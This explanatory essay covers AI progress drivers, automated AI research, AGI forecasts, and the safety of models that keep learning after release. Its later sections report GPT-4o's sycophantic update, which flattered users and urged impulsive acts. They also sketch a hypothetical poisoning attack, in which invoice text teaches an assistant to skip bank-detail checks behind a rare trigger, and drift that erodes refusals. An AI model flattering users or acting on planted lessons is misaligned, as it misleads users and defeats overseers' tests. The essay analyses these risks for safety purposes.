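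Then pretraining began to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take about one at the later rate. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics.

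Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The company doesn't say how much research and compute, the two inputs in dispute, each contributed. The acceleration is evidence against the view that pretraining was finished. Sutskever hadn't quite said that it was, since he told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

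The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact, a concern Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. Zvi doubts that this explains the acceleration. The same problem makes it hard to compare laboratories, as Hindustan Times notes in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A lower loss on company code also doesn't show that a model needs less experience to learn a new job.

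### Whether data is the real driver

Patel thinks the debate over ideas and compute overlooks data. In his essay on data for Dwarkesh Podcast, he cited an Epoch AI finding that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can copy a leader's data by distillation, but not its training tricks or small design improvements. If these were responsible for most progress, Patel argued, catching up would be harder than it is.

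The argument depends on training tricks staying secret, but Patel himself suggested that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering spread each advance. Developers of open models also find and publish their own methods, such as DeepSeek's compact cache.

Data and compute are also hard to separate here. A leader may spend heavily on reinforcement learning to find successful solutions, which a follower can then imitate cheaply. The short delay between the two would show that copying is cheap, but not whether data, compute or new ideas had produced the original solutions.

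The delay has grown since Patel wrote. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* reported a very large gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's tests, and no open model in the class of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic had introduced that class in June, so followers were more than five months behind. By Patel's reasoning, the longer delay should make data look less important, since the leaders now seem to have something harder to copy. But they may have more compute, or may be better at preventing rivals from collecting their models' answers, so the delay is weak evidence for any single driver.

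### Whether AI can supply the ideas

If ideas are the bottleneck, AI might remove it by doing the research itself. Anthropic rated the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which measure who does the work rather than how good the ideas are.

METR staff have since spent eleven weeks examining the effect on Anthropic's progress, using confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports their main estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Public models alone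 show little acceleration apart from a jump with Mythos, so this finding is compatible with a fairly steady Capabilities Index.

METR is convinced that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. METR thinks AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, though it calls that figure uncertain. If this is right, extra research work can speed up progress even when compute grows no faster than before. That would rule out the extreme case where σ is zero, unless the company moved compute from other uses to experiments.

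There could still be a ceiling on the speed-up. With σ = 0.5, the formula by Whitfill and Wu never allows more than a doubling, however much research work is done. A speed-up of 1.9 would take 19 times as much work, while a speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, would take less than twice as much. METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that is most relevant here.

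AI's ideas have been less impressive in direct tests. For one test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps averaging a little over 4% each. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

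Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 in human work. The apparent gains of two older models were random noise. The contest's organiser thought he could use about 70% of the ideas, but found many of them unoriginal. All the models did worse relative to people as their budgets grew, as you would expect if they were good at quick adjustments but poor at finding new directions.

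In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models may do better, but these results suggest that agents became good at carrying out experiments before they became good at interpreting them. The METR study of Anthropic is consistent with this. It found that AI could not yet make substantial, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

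Copies of one good researcher might not help much either. When Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from a million copies of Sutskever, he expected diminishing returns, because a laboratory wants people who think differently. He also said that pretrained models resemble one another because they learn from much the same data. Automated researchers may therefore increase the number of experiments much more than the variety of ideas behind them. Compute would then become the bottleneck again, because the additional experiments would need more of it.

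Pachocki is more optimistic. He points out that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and thinks AI could set off many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He says his company's models went from little success on open mathematical problems to answering a series of them after a single upgrade. However, mathematical proofs need almost no experiments, whereas pretraining ideas have to pass the tests of scale described above.

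Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November 2026. He said that models now need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", rather than more intelligence, to greatly surpass people in every field, according to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). His main example is the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He argued that AI research is much less demanding than proving the hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate AI research.

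His example is not yet confirmed. A mathematician at Anthropic announced on 21 November that he had found a proof with Claude's help, and Raj reported two days later that other mathematicians were still checking it. If the proof holds, the strength of the example will also depend on how much the mathematician contributed. Even if Wang is entirely right, his list leaves much of the dispute unresolved, because it includes know-how specific to one field or firm, which Patel wants models to learn on the job, and experimentation, which takes compute and time.

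### Laboratories betting on another method

Some researchers think automation can't make the present approach succeed, because language models have the wrong design. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs. His alternative is an architecture called JEPA, which Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. While a language model predicts the exact next token, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. This lets it ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves and keep what matters for acting.

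In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose combining a system that learns by watching with one that learns by acting, and adding a third that decides when to use each. A child does something similar when she watches someone stack blocks, tries it herself and goes back to watching. The proposal addresses both low sample efficiency and learning after release, which most work on language models treats as separate problems.

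The evidence that new ideas now limit progress is still slight. A robot using Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 learned to move unfamiliar objects on command, but planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, and noted that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

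Scott Alexander has a different reply to people who expect a missing idea to delay AI. According to a reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, part of his essay "New paradigms won't save you" argues that laboratories are content to scale for now, but if scaling began to fail, they could all turn to research at once and would find a new method if one existed. The companies could plausibly make that effort, since they have money, staff and compute that the researchers of 2012 lacked. But the argument doesn't show how long the search would take, and some problems in physics remain unsolved despite plenty of money and talent.

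Another reader suggested that the large laboratories may not be trying very hard at continual learning yet because a company that trains a new model every few months gains little from one that learns in use. Each customer's version would have to start again with every upgrade. If so, progress has been slow partly because scaling has worked so well, and the slow pace is weaker evidence of how difficult the problem is.

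Smaller companies have begun searching for new ideas. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product. SSI raised $8 billion of this, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia.

Nvidia announced its investment in July 2026, after getting what the companies called rare access to SSI's secret research. The deal was to increase SSI's training capacity tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Sutskever said he had research that deserved to be scaled. That fits his view that ideas come first and compute afterwards, but it also fits Patel's objection that an idea has to be shown to work at scale. Sutskever has said only that the research concerns overlooked aspects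 of how the human brain works, as The Insider reports in *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quoted an investor who expected SSI to launch its first model within days, and unnamed experts who believed that the model updated its weights while reading a document. SSI doesn't appear to have released any model or given a public demonstration by December 2026. Nvidia's investment shows that a well-informed company found the research promising. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will need, and nobody outside SSI has been able to test whether Sutskever's ideas improve generalisation.

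### What this means for AGI dates

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from disagreement about whether AGI needs a new idea. People who think present methods are enough can extrapolate from a trend. Zvi says a naive extrapolation from the METR study puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Those who think an idea is missing have to guess when someone will find it, because they can't predict that from a trend.

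Surveys mix both kinds of forecaster. In July 2026 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050, and its most accurate forecasters gave 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. These dates aren't directly comparable with the Metaculus date because the institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

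Such dates are sensitive to how likely the forecaster thinks it is that present methods are enough. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that present methods, if they are enough, will produce AGI within three years. If they aren't, AGI must wait for a new idea that has a 5% chance of being found each year. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough will have a median date before 2030. At 30% the median moves to 2033, and at 10% to 2038. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about every benchmark and still have median dates almost a decade apart.

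Automated research would bring the sceptics' dates forward too. If AI made the search for the missing idea twice as fast, the forecaster who gave present methods a 30% chance would move her median from 2033 to early 2030. This holds only if the search is limited by the amount of research work. If it is limited by large experiments, her date would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres.

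## What learning after release does to safety testing

Whenever AI systems that learn on the job arrive, their developers will have to test something that keeps changing. A laboratory now tests a model before releasing it, and because the weights never change afterwards, the results still describe the same model a year later. Amodei told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that fixed weights have made safety easier. He compared the copies of a model, which meet a huge variety of situations, to a single person whose values stay constant. If the weights kept changing, a test before release would show only what the model could do that day, as the columnist in Mint points out.

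### How long a test result stays true

Suppose a laboratory asks a model 3,000 questions designed to draw out dangerous answers, and the model refuses them all. If the model failed one time in a thousand, the chance of it refusing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

The model then learns from a month of work, and 1% of its answers to questions like these change. In the worst case, every changed answer is now dangerous:

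new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of answers that changed = 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%

Most of the changes will probably be harmless, but the old test can't show which ones are. The laboratory has to run it again.

Tests don't fully cover a frozen model either, because its answers also depend on its notes. In the bank experiment, notes let Mistral Large solve 22 tasks it had never solved without memory, and a tester who ran it without notes would have missed this ability. But people can read and delete notes, whereas nobody can read a change spread over billions of weights.

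### When users reward the wrong behaviour

A learning model's behaviour may drift without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the model's main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

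A made-up example shows how this can tip a model over. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share r of the total, the two answers earn

honest: 1.0 · (1 − r) + 0.6 · r = 1.0 − 0.4r

flattering: 0.8 · (1 − r) + 0.9 · r = 0.8 + 0.1r

The honest answer gets a higher total reward as long as r is below 0.4. Above that, training reinforces flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest answer by the same margin.

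OpenAI's own tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery, and the company relied on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

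OpenAI retrained GPT-4o offline and tested it before release. A system that updated itself during use, without those steps, would have had even less protection. OpenAI probably noticed the flattery quickly because everyone had the same version. If each customer's copy learned separately, each might start to flatter its own user, and the problem could go unreported because few people complain about an assistant that agrees with them.

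Drift can also remove good behaviour, such as refusals, because a model stores it in the same weights as everything else, much as training on cakes changed the price of loaves. The Mint column says that models tend to forget their safety training as their weights change, but it cites no measurements. In the CLaaS experiment, however, learning made a model better at keeping to its rules.

### Teaching a model badly on purpose

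Someone who hides an instruction in a document can already mislead a frozen model, but the effect ends with the conversation unless the harness saves the instruction in a note. In a model that learns from what it reads, the effect can last. A dishonest supplier might print on every invoice that changes to its bank details need no confirmation by phone. Once the bakery's assistant has learned this, it may pay a thief months later, with nothing suspicious in its context. If the developer pools what its customers' copies learn, the attack may also reach firms that have never dealt with the supplier.

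The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those posts only repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is better evidence that people will attack a system that learns in public than that they can easily change its weights.

Repeating the laboratory's 3,000 questions might not reveal such an attack, since an attacker can make the bad behaviour depend on a rare trigger, such as one supplier's name. The developer would also need records of where each lesson came from to trace the behaviour to the invoices and undo the training.

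### Dangerous skills from honest work

A model could become dangerous even if everyone who taught it meant well. Mint's columnist imagines a law firm whose assistant learns from every opinion and every correction by a partner, until it is exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit. A hospital's assistant might learn which treatments could kill a patient without anyone noticing.

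There seems to be no documented case of a released model gaining a dangerous skill in this way. But the experiments suggest that learning can be quick, since the small model in CLaaS improved greatly within 100 conversations.

The harm such a skill could do depends on who can use it. A hospital's doctors already know which drugs are lethal, so the assistant would give them little new power. It would give much more to an outsider who stole the weights, or to the public if the developer merged what the assistant learned at the hospital into a model it sold to everyone.

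### Whether use makes AI safer

In their November 2025 interview, Patel told Sutskever that he couldn't think of another engineering field where people had made the final product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. Patel thinks this is because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He also thinks gradual access to powerful AI would spread out its effects and give people time to prepare.

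Sutskever had come to put more weight on releasing AI early and in steps, because he thinks people can't prepare for something they can't imagine, and reading an essay about powerful AI is nothing like seeing it work. He predicted that when AI begins to feel powerful, the companies building it will become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public will want to act. Even if his company built superintelligence without selling anything along the way, he would still expect to release it gradually.

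Patel's argument works only if people notice failures and survive them, and if corrections last. The GPT-4o update met these conditions. But his two examples, aircraft and Linux, differ from a continual learner because they don't change themselves in use. An aircraft's design stays the same between flights, so investigators can trace a crash to a faulty part and have it replaced in every plane of that type. Linux also reaches its users as a series of fixed versions. Both examples support releasing fixed versions and improving them more than they support letting a system change itself in use.

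If an assistant that keeps learning after release makes a serious mistake, the copy responsible might already have changed by the time the developer investigates. The developer could avoid this by saving every version. At half a gigabyte per adapter, 500 updates would take up only 250 gigabytes per customer. Making a correction last is harder, because later learning could undo it.

Sutskever's argument assumes that companies and governments will respond in time to what they see. The argument applies equally to frozen models, since people can see what a powerful model does whether or not it is learning. He also suggested that the difficulty of getting an AI to learn and pursue human values may be a case of unreliable generalisation. If so, the discovery he is looking for could make a learning system safer as well as more capable, though he said such questions could not yet be answered.

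Amodei told Douthat that continual learning would create new problems of alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what people intend. He doubted that continual learning was necessary, so he wondered whether doing without it might be a way to keep AI safe. He was still sceptical of international agreements to avoid a particular path, but he thought an agreement to avoid continual learning was at least conceivable.

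That proposal relies on his view that broad training and long contexts may be enough. If they are, laboratories would lose little by leaving the weights unchanged. If Patel is right, they would be giving up what he expects to become the main source of improvement, and each would have a strong reason to cheat. The agreement would also have to define what it prohibited. A rule against untested changes to weights, for example, would still allow ChatGPT's memory and Cursor's frequent updates to Composer.

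### Rules for systems that keep changing

The European Union's AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and some medical devices. Before selling one, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification means a new assessment. Systems that keep learning have an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. (A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, has amended Article 43, and the Commission's published text does not yet include the amendments.)

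A provider can easily describe in advance how a system will adjust one setting between two limits, but doing so is much harder for an assistant meant to learn things nobody foresaw. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reads the exception as covering learning from users only within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported or contributed to the paper's series. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer regularly retrains recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups, and it isn't obvious whether the retraining is routine maintenance or a substantial modification.

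An approved change to one program can also do harm through another. In one example, a hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for high-risk patients. The provider of the risk program recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm program was designed around the old scores. A patient who would once have counted as high-risk may now fall just below the threshold and get a less sensitive alarm, even though the alarm program hasn't changed.

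General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT usually have no original assessment to compare a change with. CERRE describes human resources staff using a general assistant to summarise and compare job applications, and finds it unclear whether this makes their employer the provider of a high-risk system. If the assistant also learned from those comparisons, it could become recruitment software without anyone deciding to build it. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those on products such as medical devices.

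The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This approach also works best for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand.

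Some rules instead use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula given earlier, Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Suppose a copy went on learning from a job that produced 30,000 tokens a day. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on another

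(10²⁵ − 6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.8 trillion tokens,

which would take about 800,000 years. A model could therefore learn a whole profession without coming any closer to scrutiny, which is what worries Mint's columnist. A million copies that pooled their experience would reach the threshold in under ten months.

The columnist would make companies that use learning models strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took. A developer that had built in lasting safeguards would not be liable for what its customers taught the model, just as an electricity company isn't responsible for the wiring beyond the meter. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. But the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the original provider to share known failure modes and give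 technical access for testing, unless it had ruled out high-risk use. That help matters because a customer would struggle to take precautions against something its copy of the model had learned without anyone noticing.

### The price of testing every update

The practical remedy is to train a copy that users can't reach and release each update only after it has passed the tests again. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used automated tests, trials by its own experts, safety tests and then a comparison test on a small number of users. It released five major updates in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. On that schedule, a correction would wait five weeks on average for the next release, plus however long the tests took. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can update a narrower product much faster.

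Giving each customer a separate copy multiplies the testing. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that updated daily, and the developer repeated the 3,000 questions after every update, it would run 30 million tests a day. Weekly updates would reduce that to an average of about 4.3 million a day, but a correction could be delayed by up to a week.

The developer should also compare each version with both the previous version and the original release. If its tests can't detect declines smaller than 0.1 percentage points, 500 updates could add up to a decline of nearly 50 points without any update failing.

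Trials on real users need to be large to catch rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and somebody then has to recognise it. A larger trial wouldn't necessarily have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because the trial mainly measured how much people liked the model. OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and committing to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the user figures are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback.

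Notes can shorten the wait. The harness can immediately save the bookkeeper's correction about the vans as a note she can read and delete, while the developer tests an update to the weights. Lessons that nobody can put into words, such as what makes a clip funny, would still have to wait for the tests.
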